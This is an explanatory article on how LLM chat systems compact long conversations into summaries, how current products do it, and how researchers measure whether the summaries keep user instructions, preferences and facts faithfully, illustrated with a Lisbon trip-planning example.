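# How faithfully AI chat systems summarise their own earlier conversation

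## What happens to a long conversation when it no longer fits?

Chat systems built on language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read only a limited amount of text at a time. A long enough conversation exceeds that limit. Many systems then replace the earlier part with something much shorter, usually a summary written by a language model. Developers call this compaction.

After a compaction, the model reads the summary instead of the earlier messages. If the summary omits a request or records a suggestion as a decision, the model has nothing to check it against unless the system also lets it look things up in the transcript, the full word-for-word record of the conversation. Users can easily miss the change because the app may still show them every message.

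### Tokens and the context window

Language models handle text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, estimates roughly four characters per token in its example code. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can read in one request. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, put the windows of current leading models at 100,000 to 1 million tokens, roughly 150 to 2,500 pages of dense text.

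The user's messages are only part of what fills the window. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the rest: the system prompt (the developer's opening instructions to the model), the definitions of any tools the model may use, every tool result, image and document, and the reply the model is about to write, including its reasoning. Anthropic's Claude apps always reserve some of the window for the reply, so the longest possible conversation is slightly shorter than the window.

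The history fills the window because the model retains nothing between requests. To get an answer to the fortieth message, an application must also send everything before it. Anthropic's API, which other developers' programs use to reach Claude, is stateless by default, so Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation with each request. Developers may even write the earlier assistant messages themselves. The model has no private memory to compare them with, so the text in the request is, in effect, its only record of the conversation. A newer feature in beta stores the conversation on Anthropic's servers for a few minutes so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but the model still has to process it.

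If the input alone is larger than the context window, Anthropic's API rejects the request with an error, and the conversation stops until someone shortens it.

### Why systems shorten the history early

Most systems compact the conversation before that error occurs, partly to reduce cost. If each turn adds m tokens, the request at turn n carries about nm tokens, and the first n requests together carry about m × n(n + 1)/2. A hundred turns of 1,000 tokens each make a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but the model processes about 5 million in total. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching, a discount on text that the model has already processed in an earlier request. Earendil's *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), which describes an open-source coding agent, points out that the discount applies only while the beginning of the request stays exactly the same. The first request after a compaction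 therefore loses the discount for everything from the summary onward.

Each new token also takes longer to produce when the history is long. But compaction takes time too. Cim and colleagues measured this in a test system that paused while each summary was written. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and a threshold of 16,000 tokens, the system compacted 15 times in a run, and the pauses took up 62% of the total time. With a threshold of 96,000 tokens, it compacted twice, and the pauses took up 14.5%. A low threshold therefore keeps requests short, but the system pauses and loses detail more often.

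Length also affects the quality of the answers. Anthropic states that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, an effect informally called "context rot". Cim and colleagues cite earlier research for the same point and add that it applies to summarising too, because a model that has to compress 96,000 tokens must first read them all, which it does poorly.

A large window is therefore no guarantee that the original text stays in use for long. In May 2026 the default trigger in Anthropic's *Compaction* was 150,000 tokens, about 15% of the million-token window of the Claude models of that time. In Claude Cowork, one of Anthropic's agent products, the model Sonnet 5 has a window of 1 million tokens and compacts at 500,000, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

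### One compaction, step by step

Suppose a chat assistant has a window of 200,000 tokens and compacts the conversation when the window is 90% full. Someone has used a single conversation for weeks to plan a move to another city. Near the start, they wrote that they couldn't take a flat above the second floor because of a bad knee, and the assistant promised to give every rent in euros.

After each turn the application counts the tokens. When the count reaches 180,000, it sends the old turns in a separate request to the compactor, with an instruction to summarise them. The compactor is the model and prompt that produce the shorter version. The model may be the one used for the chat or a cheaper one. According to Earendil, Pi also replaces its usual system prompt for this step, which describes an expert coding assistant, with one that describes a context summarisation assistant.

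The application receives a summary, perhaps 3,000 tokens long, and replaces the old turns with it in what it will send next. When the user writes again, the model reads the system prompt, the summary, any recent turns that the application kept, and the new message. If the summary contains "prefers lower floors", that is all the model has about the knee. If it doesn't mention euros, the model has no record of the promise.

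In symbols, let H be the history, L the size of the window and C the compactor. Compaction starts when

length(H) ≥ θ × L

where θ is a fraction that the developer chooses, 0.9 in the example. (Some systems use a fixed number of tokens instead.) The summary C(H) then takes the place of H. A system that keeps recent turns splits H into an older part A and a recent part B, and the next request carries C(A) followed by B.

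The same history can yield different summaries, so C is not a function in the strict sense. Cim and colleagues ran four compactors ten times each on identical histories with an identical prompt. At 4,000 tokens of history, the standard deviation of the summary's length was 20% to 34% of the mean, depending on the model. At 96,000 tokens it was 43% to 172%, and the content of the summaries also diverged more.

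The summary also grows much more slowly than the history. In the same experiments, an input of about 2,000 tokens produced a summary 48% as long, and an input of about 98,000 tokens produced one 3% as long. Asking for a "very detailed" summary instead of a concise one barely changed this. The four models tested were open models with 8 to 120 billion parameters, much weaker than those in today's leading chat products, so the exact figures may not apply to those products. The test material is closer to ordinary chat than most in this field, since one of the two test sets consists of long multi-session conversations. Anthropic's *Context editing* gives an illustrative example, not a measurement, with a similar ratio, in which a history of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to 2,000 or 3,000.

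### What each design keeps word for word

The simplest compactor is a rule that drops the oldest turns. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a developer tutorial that the company has since archived, includes a version that keeps the last N turns word for word and drops everything older. A turn is one user message and everything that follows it up to the next user message. Because no model rewrites the text, this method cannot misquote what was said. According to OpenAI, the drawback is that the assistant can seem to forget promises and preferences mid-session.

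Some systems drop less of the conversation. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's published software for testing models, has a trimming mode that keeps 80% of messages by default and always keeps the system prompt and the original input, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*.

Another rule removes only old tool results. This suits agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or a file editor, because one file or results page can take up more room than many messages. Anthropic's API starts clearing results at 100,000 tokens by default. It keeps the last three tool uses and replaces each older result with a placeholder that marks the removal for the model. The user's and assistant's messages stay word for word. An ordinary chat with few tool calls has little to clear, so the system has to cut the conversation itself.

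Most of the products below summarise. The strictest design replaces the entire message history with a single summary message, as the compaction feature in Anthropic's software kit for developers does. More often, the developer keeps the most recent messages unchanged. Pi keeps about 20,000 tokens, which Earendil equates to roughly 5 to 20 turns. In OpenAI's tutorial, the summary enters the history as an invented exchange in which the user asks for a summary and the assistant supplies one, so the user's original requests reappear in a message attributed to the assistant.

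A conversation that continues after one compaction will eventually need another. If S₁ is the first summary and H₂ the turns that came after it, the second summary is S₂ = C(S₁ + H₂). Anthropic's API works this way because it drops every message before the latest summary, so the compactor never receives the original turns again. Inspect likewise starts from an existing summary when it detects one. Only the recent turns are still in their original words, and the oldest have been rewritten once for each compaction.

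According to OpenAI, trimming a conversation loses context, while summarising it can distort context. An error in the summary can then affect every later answer.

### What current products do

Anthropic offers developers two kinds of compaction, both in beta. In the threshold version, the API compacts the conversation automatically when it reaches a set length, which in May 2026 developers could set at 50,000 tokens or more. The default prompt in Anthropic's documentation is a short request for anything that would help the work continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It has no line about standing instructions, which are requirements a user sets for all later turns, such as "ask before you delete". The prompt in the company's software kit is more specific and includes "Any promises made to the user" among the things to preserve. Developers can replace either prompt.

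By November 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommended compaction on demand over the threshold version. In compaction on demand, the developer's program decides when to request a summary. It can have the summary written while the conversation continues and keep the last few turns word for word. The threshold version can keep those turns only if the developer pauses it and puts them back manually.

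Users of the Claude apps don't choose any of this. On paid plans, if the user has switched on code execution, Claude summarises earlier messages when the conversation nears the limit. Anthropic says users may notice Claude "organizing its thoughts" when this happens. The company also keeps the full chat history so that Claude can refer back to it. Keeping the history does not ensure that Claude consults it often, or that it does so when the summary is wrong.

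In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, what happens to an instruction during compaction depends on where it is kept. After compaction, the agent re-reads up to five recently modified files and automatically reloads most of what it loaded at startup. Rules that it loaded mid-conversation because they apply only to certain folders are summarised with everything else. Anthropic advises users to put rules that must persist in the project's main instruction file. Ordinary chat users type most of their requirements into the conversation itself, which compaction rewrites.

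OpenAI's API instead carries the earlier conversation forward in an encrypted item, which OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The server creates this item when the conversation reaches a threshold set by the developer (200,000 tokens in the documentation's examples). The shortened history can also include items from the old one, and a sample response from OpenAI keeps the user's message word for word beside the encrypted item. Keeping messages this way protects a user's instructions better than most designs do, but the guide does not promise that every user message survives. According to Vercel, a company that relays requests to model providers, OpenAI's coding agent Codex calls the same service automatically when a developer connects it through Vercel's gateway.

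Google leaves more of the work to developers. Its *Manage application history* guidance covers applications that call a stateless API, which have to count tokens, store the history and shorten it themselves. Google's *Session compacting with the Prompt API*, which covers the language model inside the Chrome browser, warns that the browser will start "silently discarding conversation history" once the context window overflows. A website can listen for a signal that this is about to happen and compact the conversation first by summarising each message, closing the old session and opening a new one with the shortened history.

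| System | When it compacts | What stays word for word | Form of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, threshold version | At 150,000 tokens by default (May 2026) | No earlier turns, unless the developer puts them back | A block that goes back to the developer |
| OpenAI API | At a threshold that the developer sets | Some items, which can include user messages | Encrypted |
| Pi | Near the limit, or on the user's command | About 20,000 recent tokens | Plain text in the session |
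| Inspect, summary mode | At 90% of the window by default | System prompt and original input | A summary message |
| Chrome's Prompt API | When the website chooses, before overflow | Up to the website | Up to the website |

A plain-text summary may not be clear to a person. In a sample prompt, Anthropic tells the model to optimise for its own ability to continue working, "not human readability". Pi's summary has sections for the goal, progress and key decisions, and because it is ordinary text, a user can read it or continue from it with a different model.

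Systems vary just as much in how they notify users. Mux, a coding tool from the company Coder, displays a warning as the conversation approaches its threshold, by default 70% of the window. An August 2026 proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to the programs that display them, would let an agent report that a compaction has happened and show the user a readable version of the summary.

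Products also differ in whether they keep the original transcript, which limits what anyone can check afterwards. Inspect shortens only the model's input and keeps every message in its own records. The compaction feature in OpenAI's software kit for agents replaces the stored session with the shortened history, so a developer who wants the original has to save a separate copy.

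## When is a summary faithful to a conversation?

A faithful summary gives a correct account of the conversation, even where the people in it were mistaken. In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) distinguish faithfulness errors, in which a model departs from its input, from factuality errors, in which it departs from verifiable facts about the world. If a user wrongly writes that a museum in Lisbon opens on Mondays, a faithful summary records that the user expects it to be open then. If a compactor corrects the opening hours without noting the change, the model receives the right hours but a less accurate record of what the user believed.

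### Omission, distortion and invention

An omission is something in the transcript that still matters but is missing from the summary. A distortion is something the summary keeps but with a changed meaning, speaker, scope or degree of certainty. Each separately checkable statement in the summary is an entry, and an invention is an entry that nothing in the transcript supports.

In the flat-hunting chat described earlier, the missing promise about euros is an omission. "Prefers lower floors" is a distortion, because it presents a medical limit as a preference. If the summary also said the user had picked a flat when they had not, that would be an invention.

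*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) lists several ways a summary can distort a conversation: a firm requirement becomes vague, a number changes, a "no" disappears, a rule is attached to the wrong object, or an option the user rejected reappears as available.

It is not always clear whether a summary has distorted the conversation or invented something. Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, describe an agent whose user asked it to send a friend some movie titles "as per their request". The summary turned this into a task to send the friend "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found, including those the friend had not asked for. Nothing in the transcript called for the whole list, but the entry clearly derives from a real request, and Min and Chen class it as a rewritten constraint. They keep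 a separate class for invented deliverables, where the summary includes an instruction to report a result that was never part of the task. A workable test is to look for a passage in the conversation that the entry garbles, and to class the entry as a distortion if there is one.

### Precision, coverage and sufficiency

People who call a summary faithful may mean any of three things. They may mean that the transcript supports everything in it. This is precision:

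precision = entries that the transcript supports / all entries

They may instead mean that nothing important is missing. This is coverage. If a live item is anything in the transcript that still matters at the moment of compaction, then

coverage = live items that the summary keeps with their meaning intact / all live items

An invention lowers only precision and an omission lowers only coverage, while a distortion of a live item lowers both.

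People may also call a summary faithful if the model can carry on as though it still had the full history. This property, called sufficiency, concerns the model's behaviour. Let H be the full history, S the summary and q the user's next message. The summary is sufficient for q if the model replies to S and q as it would have replied to H and q. A model can answer the same text differently each time, so the comparison is between two probability distributions over replies. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to tool-using agents in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*. They returned an agent to the exact state it was in at a compaction, then let it finish the task nine times with the earlier text and nine times with the summary.

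All three standards leave something for the assessor to decide. For precision, the assessor must decide what counts as a source. Min and Chen count an entry as supported if a tool result or the previous summary establishes it. They exclude the user's task description because their agent can still read it in full. In a chat without tools, this definition would leave every preference and promise unsupported, since these come from the user's and the assistant's messages. The transcript is a better source for chat because it includes those messages, and because the previous summary may already contain an error.

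Judging a summary's coverage requires deciding what still matters, and a message's age is a poor guide. *StateComp* (2026), which concerns when agents should compress their history, gives the example of an error message. The message's full text may determine the next step in debugging, but a short note can replace it once the agent has found the cause. But an instruction can remain in force for the whole conversation. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat a standing instruction as binding until the user revises or revokes it or its scope ends. They also point out that removing such an instruction leaves the main goal intact, so a summary can look complete without it.

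How much detail to expect is also a matter of judgement. In *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked summaries of 192 conversations between a person and an AI assistant. They found that 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one entire turn and 73.4% left out at least one detail. The researchers call the test for any missing detail extremely harsh and say that what a summary needs to include depends entirely on the user.

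### A worked example: the trip to Lisbon

Suppose a user is planning a short holiday with a chat assistant. They prefer Lisbon but have not decided. They set a budget of 1,800 euros and later raised it to 2,000. They told the assistant to book nothing without their approval, and the assistant promised to flag non-refundable fares. The dates are 3 to 7 May, and the user is vegetarian. The assistant also suggested a hotel, but the user changed the subject and never replied.

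The conversation then reaches the compaction threshold, and the compactor writes a summary with four entries.

| In the conversation | In the summary | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lisbon preferred, still undecided | Going to Lisbon | Distortion: a preference has become a decision |
| Limit raised from 1,800 to 2,000 euros | Limit 1,800 | Distortion: an old value has replaced the current one |
| Book nothing without a go-ahead | (nothing) | Omission |
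| Assistant will flag non-refundable fares | (nothing) | Omission |
| 3 to 7 May | 3 to 7 May | Correct |
| User is vegetarian | (nothing) | Omission |
| No reply about the hotel | User approved the hotel | Invention |

Only the dates are right. Precision is therefore 1/4 and coverage 1/6.

A more lenient assessor would get different numbers from the same text. Someone who accepts any mention of a topic would also credit the entries about Lisbon and the budget, which raises coverage to 3/6. Someone who only looks for a matching passage would find 1,800 euros in an early message and put precision at 2/4. Both formulas also count every item equally, although an unwanted booking would harm the user far more than a forgotten promise to flag fares. Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest weighting each item by the harm of losing it.

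Whether the summary is enough depends on what the user writes next. If they ask how many nights they will be away, the dates are enough. If they ask for a restaurant on the first evening, a model with only the summary may suggest a steakhouse. If they write "can you sort out the flights?", a model with the full transcript should check that Lisbon is final, search within 2,000 euros, point out any non-refundable fares and wait for approval. With only the summary, it could buy a non-refundable ticket to a city the user hadn't settled on. The wrong limit may do no harm unless every suitable combination of flight and hotel costs between 1,800 and 2,000 euros.

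Small changes to this summary show that it can do well on one standard and badly on another. If it is cut down to the dates, precision rises to 1/1 but coverage stays at 1/6. If it instead records all six live items correctly but keeps the false entry about the hotel, coverage is 6/6 and precision is 6/7. Both scores are high, but the model now reads that it may book only with a go-ahead and that the user has approved the hotel, so it could reasonably take the approval as the go-ahead and book.

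There is also some evidence that having the facts available is not always enough for sufficiency. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, tested an agent in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps where it could look up earlier information again. At each decision point, they sampled 24 possible next actions and measured how far these diverged from the agent's choices with the full history, where 0 means no difference. The divergence was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the newer turns word for word, 0.233 when the compactor had worked those turns into the summary, and 0.289 when they were missing. By this measure, summarising the recent turns closed only about 40% of the gap between dropping them and keeping them word for word.

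The experiment does not fully separate the possible causes. The summaries may have left out information or included errors about progress, or the agent may have used their contents poorly. The agent was also operating apps, so the effect may be larger or smaller in chat.

### Why a conversation is harder to summarise than a document

A report or article usually has one voice, and its author has settled most questions before anyone reads it, whereas the speakers in a conversation settle things as they go. Ramnath and colleagues add that the relevant information in a conversation is scattered over many turns, and that the summariser has to convert "I" and "you" into a third-person account.

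That change of perspective makes it easy to credit the wrong speaker. *CONFIT* (2021), an earlier study of dialogue summaries, gives the example of a summary that should have said "Mohit asked Darlene about the test" but reversed the names. In a chat with an assistant, the same error can turn the assistant's suggestion into the user's request, or the assistant's promise into the user's. If the summary of the Lisbon chat said that the user would look out for non-refundable fares, the assistant would have no reason to do so.

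The summariser also has to distinguish what one person proposed from what the other accepted. People often agree without saying so, and readers infer the agreement. *CONFIT* and other early studies mostly looked at conversations between people, where the same problem arises. *Analyzing and Evaluating Faithfulness in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) includes a class of error for wrong conclusions drawn from events that the speakers contradicted or never confirmed. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (2024) uses the term "circumstantial inference" for conclusions that the conversation suggests but does not directly support, and defends some of them as reasonable in open-ended conversation. The approved hotel is such an inference. The user didn't object, so perhaps they liked it. That may be a fair guess for someone skimming the chat afterwards, but it is dangerous for an assistant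 that can make bookings.

A summary can easily lose how certain a claim was, because English expresses certainty in small optional words. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, notes that many other languages require speakers to mark grammatically whether they saw something, inferred it or heard it from someone else. In English, a compactor can delete "probably" or "reportedly" and still have a well-formed sentence. Kwon therefore separates three outcomes for an uncertain claim: the stored text keeps the qualifier, presents the claim as fact, or omits the claim. In earlier work that Kwon cites, 55% of stored notes based on conversational hearsay failed to preserve how certain the claim was, against 7% of those based on business email. The notes came from memory systems, which store short facts for later sessions and do not replace a whole conversation, but the comparison suggests that informal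 talk is harder to summarise faithfully.

Even a plain report of what someone did can overstate the evidence. Ramnath and colleagues give the example of an assistant that says it is looking up a recipe. A summary that says the search happened claims more than the transcript shows, because the transcript contains only the assistant's statement. They regard this as acceptable when little is at stake, but as a problem in, for instance, a conversation between a bank and a client.

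A few words can also determine how much of a conversation an instruction applies to. Wang and colleagues use the example of a user who asks the assistant to email Sarah, "but show me the draft before sending anything from now on". The request to email Sarah is complete once the email is sent, but the request to see drafts applies to every later email. A summary that records "user wanted to see the draft to Sarah" is accurate about that email but omits the lasting rule. A summary can make the opposite error by turning a request about a single message into a rule for the whole conversation.

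Finally, speakers change their minds. The transcript of the Lisbon chat contains both 1,800 and 2,000 euros, and only the order of the messages shows which limit is current. Compactors can get this right. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, on conversations in which someone was first described as an administrator and later lost that role. When the conversation itself contained the correction, both products stored the current role. When the change happened outside the conversation, they kept the old role as a plain fact. The test used only four conversations per condition, and the corrections were explicit ("her admin was revoked"). If a user merely starts talking about 2,000-euro options, the compactor has to infer that the limit has changed.

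### No summary is safe for every question

However careful the compactor, a short summary cannot support a correct answer to every question about a long conversation. Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, give the argument in a simple form. Take two different histories that lead to the same summary:

C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

In H₁ the user told the assistant not to book anything without approval. In H₂ they told it to book as soon as it found a fare within the limit. Suppose the summary in both cases is "planning a trip for 3 to 7 May, limit 2,000 euros". The user now asks, "Will you check with me before you book?" The right answer is yes after H₁ and no after H₂, but the model gets the same text in both cases. Even if it guesses, answering yes with probability p, it is right with probability p after H₁ and at most 1 − p after H₂, so in one of the two cases it is right at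 most half the time.

Such pairs must exist once the history is long enough. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin and may later have to report any one of the results. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences of n tosses, but a summary of B bits can take only 2ᴮ forms, so at least two sequences share a summary when n is larger than B. A real compactor may summarise the same history differently each time, but the argument applies to any summary it writes that another history could also have produced.

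How long a summary has to be depends on the questions it must answer. In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) treat compaction as a problem in which one party knows the history and sends a single message to another, who must answer a question using only that message. They prove that the shortest summary that keeps errors below a chosen level is exactly as long as the shortest message that does so. A system that knows the likely questions in advance can aim for a low average error across them. Guarding against the worst possible question requires a summary at least as long, and often longer.

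Their main example is a list of N software packages drawn from a much larger set of U possible ones. To answer correctly whether any given package is on the list, a summary needs at least N log₂(U/N) bits, which is hardly shorter than the list itself when U is far larger than N. A summary can be much shorter if some errors are allowed. A Bloom filter, a compact data structure for checking whether an item is in a set, needs about 1.44 N log₂(1/ε) bits if it may wrongly answer yes in a fraction ε of cases. When ε is 1%, that is less than 10 bits per package, however long the names are.

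Real compactors can fall well short of these limits. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service a set of 15,000 items and told it that the only later questions would be whether an item was in the set. Its answers were little better than random guesses and far worse than those from a Bloom filter of the same size. Few chats contain such a long list, so this result is weak evidence of how well the service would handle six facts about a holiday. The theorem covers only a single compaction and assumes that the questioner has not seen the summary, so it does not apply to a user who reads the summary and then asks about whatever is missing.

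The two-histories argument does not show that summaries usually fail, because most histories that share a summary differ in ways that never come up again, such as how the user phrased a greeting. When Min and colleagues ran paired continuations from the same starting point, 150 of 197 compactions did not lower the agent's success rate, and only 11 lowered it by more than 50 percentage points. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, since there were nine attempts on each side. However, 151 of the 197 compactions made the agent take more steps. Belcak and colleagues compacted two commercial models' work at thresholds of 36,000 tokens or less, and accuracy on six sets of agent tasks never fell more than 3.7 percentage points below accuracy with the full history.

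The argument does not excuse the summary of the Lisbon chat either, because all six live items fit into about fifty words and the compactor did not have to drop any for lack of space. The argument also applies only when a model must answer from the summary alone. A model that detects missing information can ask the user for it, and Belcak and colleagues point out that the coin-toss problem disappears if the agent can search a stored record of its earlier messages.

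Many agents have a further advantage because their work remains in files they can reopen. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that this is why compaction lowers scores so little on common agent tests, and that rules which exist only in the conversation lack this protection. In an ordinary chat, most of the user's requests exist only in the conversation. If a summary omits that the user is vegetarian, the model can't look it up unless the product lets it search the transcript.

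## How is the fidelity of a summary measured?

Researchers check a summary's entries against the transcript, ask questions whose answers are in the transcript, plant an instruction and look for it in the summary, or observe what the model does afterwards. No single test covers precision, coverage and sufficiency, and each method would find some of the errors in the Lisbon summary and miss others. Most rely on an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a summary keeps or supports a statement, so the judge's mistakes affect the result.

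### Metrics inherited from document summaries

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004, was for years the standard metric for summaries. It counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. The pyramid method, from the same year, compares a summary with several human ones and gives more weight to content that more of them include. Both methods need reference summaries, and nobody writes one when a chat reaches its limit. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) rules out ROUGE for compaction for this reason. Word overlap would be a poor guide anyway, since "book nothing without approval" and "book without approval" have opposite meanings but differ by only one word.

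Around 2020, researchers began to compare summaries with the source text instead. FEQA (2020) generated questions from the summary and checked whether the document gave the same answers. QuestEval (2021) added questions from the document, so that missing content also lowered the score. G-Eval (2023) had GPT-4 grade the summary directly. Studies of dialogue such as *CONFIT* added types of error common in conversation. Chen, Pan and colleagues object that source-based metrics treat all facts as equally important, whereas a compactor has to choose which to keep.

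*CompactionRL* (2026), which trains agents to work across compactions, still used direct grading. It had Claude Opus 5 grade summaries from 79 coding tasks three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Summaries by the agent trained with compaction averaged 3.52, and those by an agent trained without it averaged 3.30. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.02 to 0.42. Such scores can be used to rank two compactors, but they can't show whether either one kept a particular instruction, such as to ask the user before booking.

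### Checking entries against the transcript

A more precise method splits the summary into entries and looks for a source for each one. Min and Chen's version for agents treats each bullet point as an entry. For each entry, a keyword search finds the three best-matching passages in the tool results. A judge model called Jev then receives all the entries, the passages and the previous summary in one request. It returns the probability that each entry contains information from one of these sources, and an entry below 0.5 counts as unsupported.

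A version for chat would also have to search the user's and the assistant's messages, and Min and Chen have not tested this. It should catch the invented hotel approval in the Lisbon summary. It might pass the outdated limit of 1,800 euros, because the search could return the early message with that figure but not the later correction.

Whether an entry has a source is also a separate question from whether it is correct. Min and Chen checked 298 entries that recorded decisions or open tasks, and counted an entry as correct if following it would not make the task fail. They found that 92.2% of the supported entries were correct, compared with 90.6% of the unsupported ones. A supported entry can be wrong because the agent drew a wrong conclusion from a real observation, and an unsupported entry can be correct because the compactor guessed well about what to do next.

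The method cannot detect the missing approval rule, because it tests only the entries that are in the summary. A check that tests only for contradictions is weaker still. It would pass even the hotel approval, because the user never replied about the hotel and nothing in the transcript contradicts the entry.

An assessor has to start from the transcript to find omissions. Salle and colleagues did this for 44 real coding sessions. Claude Sonnet 5 first read each conversation up to the compaction, without seeing the summary, and listed the user's stated requirements that still applied, with a word-for-word quote for each. In a separate step, the same model used only the summary and this list to mark each requirement as preserved, dropped or contradicted. The summaries lost about 51 of the 269 requirements (19%). Only 3 of these were contradicted, so a check for contradictions would have missed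 the other 48 or so.

This approach checks only the requirements on the first list. Salle and colleagues told the model to prefer precision over quantity and to leave out preferences that it could only infer. This keeps doubtful requirements off the list, but it also excludes much of what users of ordinary chat convey indirectly.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, check in both directions. They test memory products on long conversations between 20 simulated users and an assistant. The test data include a list of the facts that a system should record, each with a weight wᵢ for its importance. A judge, GPT-4o, gives each fact a score sᵢ of 1 if the system recorded it fully, 0.5 if partly and 0 if not at all:

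weighted recall = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

This is weighted coverage, so omitting an allergy can lower the score more than omitting a film. The judge also scores every recorded fact for accuracy, which corresponds to precision.

Another score covers errors like the hotel approval. The conversations contain false details that the assistant mentions and the user never confirms, and the researchers count how many of these a system leaves out. The product Memobase left out 80.8%, but it recorded only 14.6% of the facts it should have. MemOS recorded 74.1% of those facts but left out only 44.9% of the false details. The two scores should be read together, because a system that stores very little will also leave out most false details.

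### Asking questions that the transcript answers

An assessor can also write questions whose answers are in the transcript and put them to a model that has only the summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) calls the share of facts that the model still gets right "fact recall", and measures how this share changes as the summary gets shorter.

*LANTERN* (2026), which describes a system that restores earlier parts of a conversation after compaction, uses a variant without an answering model. The researchers took 1,894 facts from 94 conversations, about 20 from each, and compacted every conversation at its halfway point except for the last four messages. An LLM judge checked whether the answer to each question was present in the restored text. This measures what information is available to the model, and a separate test has commercial models answer the questions to check whether they use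 it.

It helps to count wrong answers and missing answers separately. In *HaluMem*, 53.0% of answers using the memory product Mem0 were correct, 19.2% were wrong or invented, and 27.8% failed because the memory was missing. With the Lisbon summary, "What is the budget?" would produce a wrong answer and "Does the user eat meat?" should produce none. But a model that guesses can give a wrong answer when the summary omits a fact, so the split partly reflects how often the model guesses.

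A wrong answer doesn't show where the system failed. The system may never have recorded the fact, may have failed to update it, or may have recorded it correctly and then misread it. Chen, Niu and colleagues score the recording and updating of facts separately for this reason.

Questions written from the transcript test only what their author thought to ask. They are unlikely to expose inventions, because nobody writes a question about an approval that the user never gave. FEQA generated its questions from the summary, so it was unlikely to expose omissions instead. Questions can also make a summary look more useful than it is. A model may correctly answer "Did the user set any rules about booking?" from a line in the summary, yet overlook that line when the user asks for a flight.

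### Planting an instruction

People can disagree about which instructions in a real conversation still apply, so Wang and colleagues add one themselves. They wrote 15 instructions, three for each of five types: what the assistant does, what it discloses, how it reaches an answer, which option it prefers and how it formats the reply. They inserted each one into 50 long conversations per scenario, which gives 750 tests for each compactor. By default, the instruction is in the first user message and begins with "For the rest of this session". After compaction, GPT-5.4 receives only the instruction and the summary, and answers yes or no to whether the summary still contains it as an instruction for the whole session. This check does not assess whether the assistant obeyed the instruction.

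The researchers know exactly what the summary should contain, and they can move or reword the instruction while keeping everything else the same. But the method measures only whether the summary keeps that instruction, and a summary could do so while getting the rest of the conversation wrong. A yes-or-no verdict also can't record distortions, so a summary that changes the medical limit to "prefers lower floors" has to be counted as either keeping the limit or losing it.

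The test conversations are also artificial. No single chat in the source data was long enough, so Wang and colleagues joined an average of 128 real ChatGPT conversations on similar topics to reach about 100,000 tokens. A compactor might reasonably treat a request at the start of such a text as no longer in force, even if it includes the words "for the rest of this session". To check this, the researchers also collected 126 instructions that people had written in real software issues, each with the record of the coding agent that worked on the issue. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of these instructions, so planting does not fully explain the losses. This check covers only coding, and there is no equivalent for natural instructions in chat.

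### Effective retention

An instruction can be in the summary without affecting what the model does. So Wang and colleagues also wrote a later request for each planted instruction, with two possible replies, one that follows the instruction and one that breaks it. In one example, the user has told the assistant to draft emails but never send them, and later writes, "Email Sarah and let her know I'll be late." A model reads the summary and the request and picks a reply. Compliance is the share of cases where it picks the reply that follows the instruction.

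With two options, even a model that knows nothing of the instruction will often choose correctly. The researchers correct for this with a measure they call effective retention:

effective retention = (compacted compliance − compliance without the instruction) / (upper bound − compliance without the instruction)

Compliance without the instruction is measured by having the model read the full history with the instruction left out. The upper bound is measured by having it read a summary with the instruction added back just before the request. A value of 1 means the summary was as effective as this reminder, and 0 means it had no effect.

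In the tool-use scenario, the open model gpt-oss-120b wrote summaries with Anthropic's default prompt. Compliance was 58.5% with those summaries, 46.1% without the instruction and 98.3% at the upper bound:

(58.5 − 46.1) / (98.3 − 46.1) = 12.4 / 52.2 ≈ 0.24

The model chose the compliant reply 46.1% of the time with no instruction, so only 12.4 points of the 58.5% can be credited to the summaries. The upper bound separates a lost instruction from a model that ignores instructions. If the model had complied only 60% of the time with the instruction in its context, the same 58.5% would have given an effective retention of 12.4 / 13.9, or 0.89, meaning the compactor had preserved most of the instruction's effect. In the chat scenario, the same compactor reached 54.6%, against 51.2% without the instruction and an upper bound of 93.6%, for an effective retention of about 0.08.

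The upper bound is the model's compliance after a fresh reminder of the instruction, so the published measure shows how far the summary falls short of that reminder rather than of the full transcript. In the tool-use scenario, the model complied only 65.1% of the time when it had the full history, including the instruction, because it often failed to apply something it had read 100,000 tokens earlier. Using that figure as the upper bound raises the result from 0.24 to 12.4 / 19.0, or 0.65. In the chat scenario, the same change raises it from 0.08 to about 0.43. The recalculated measure is closer to sufficiency, which compares the summary with the transcript it replaced.

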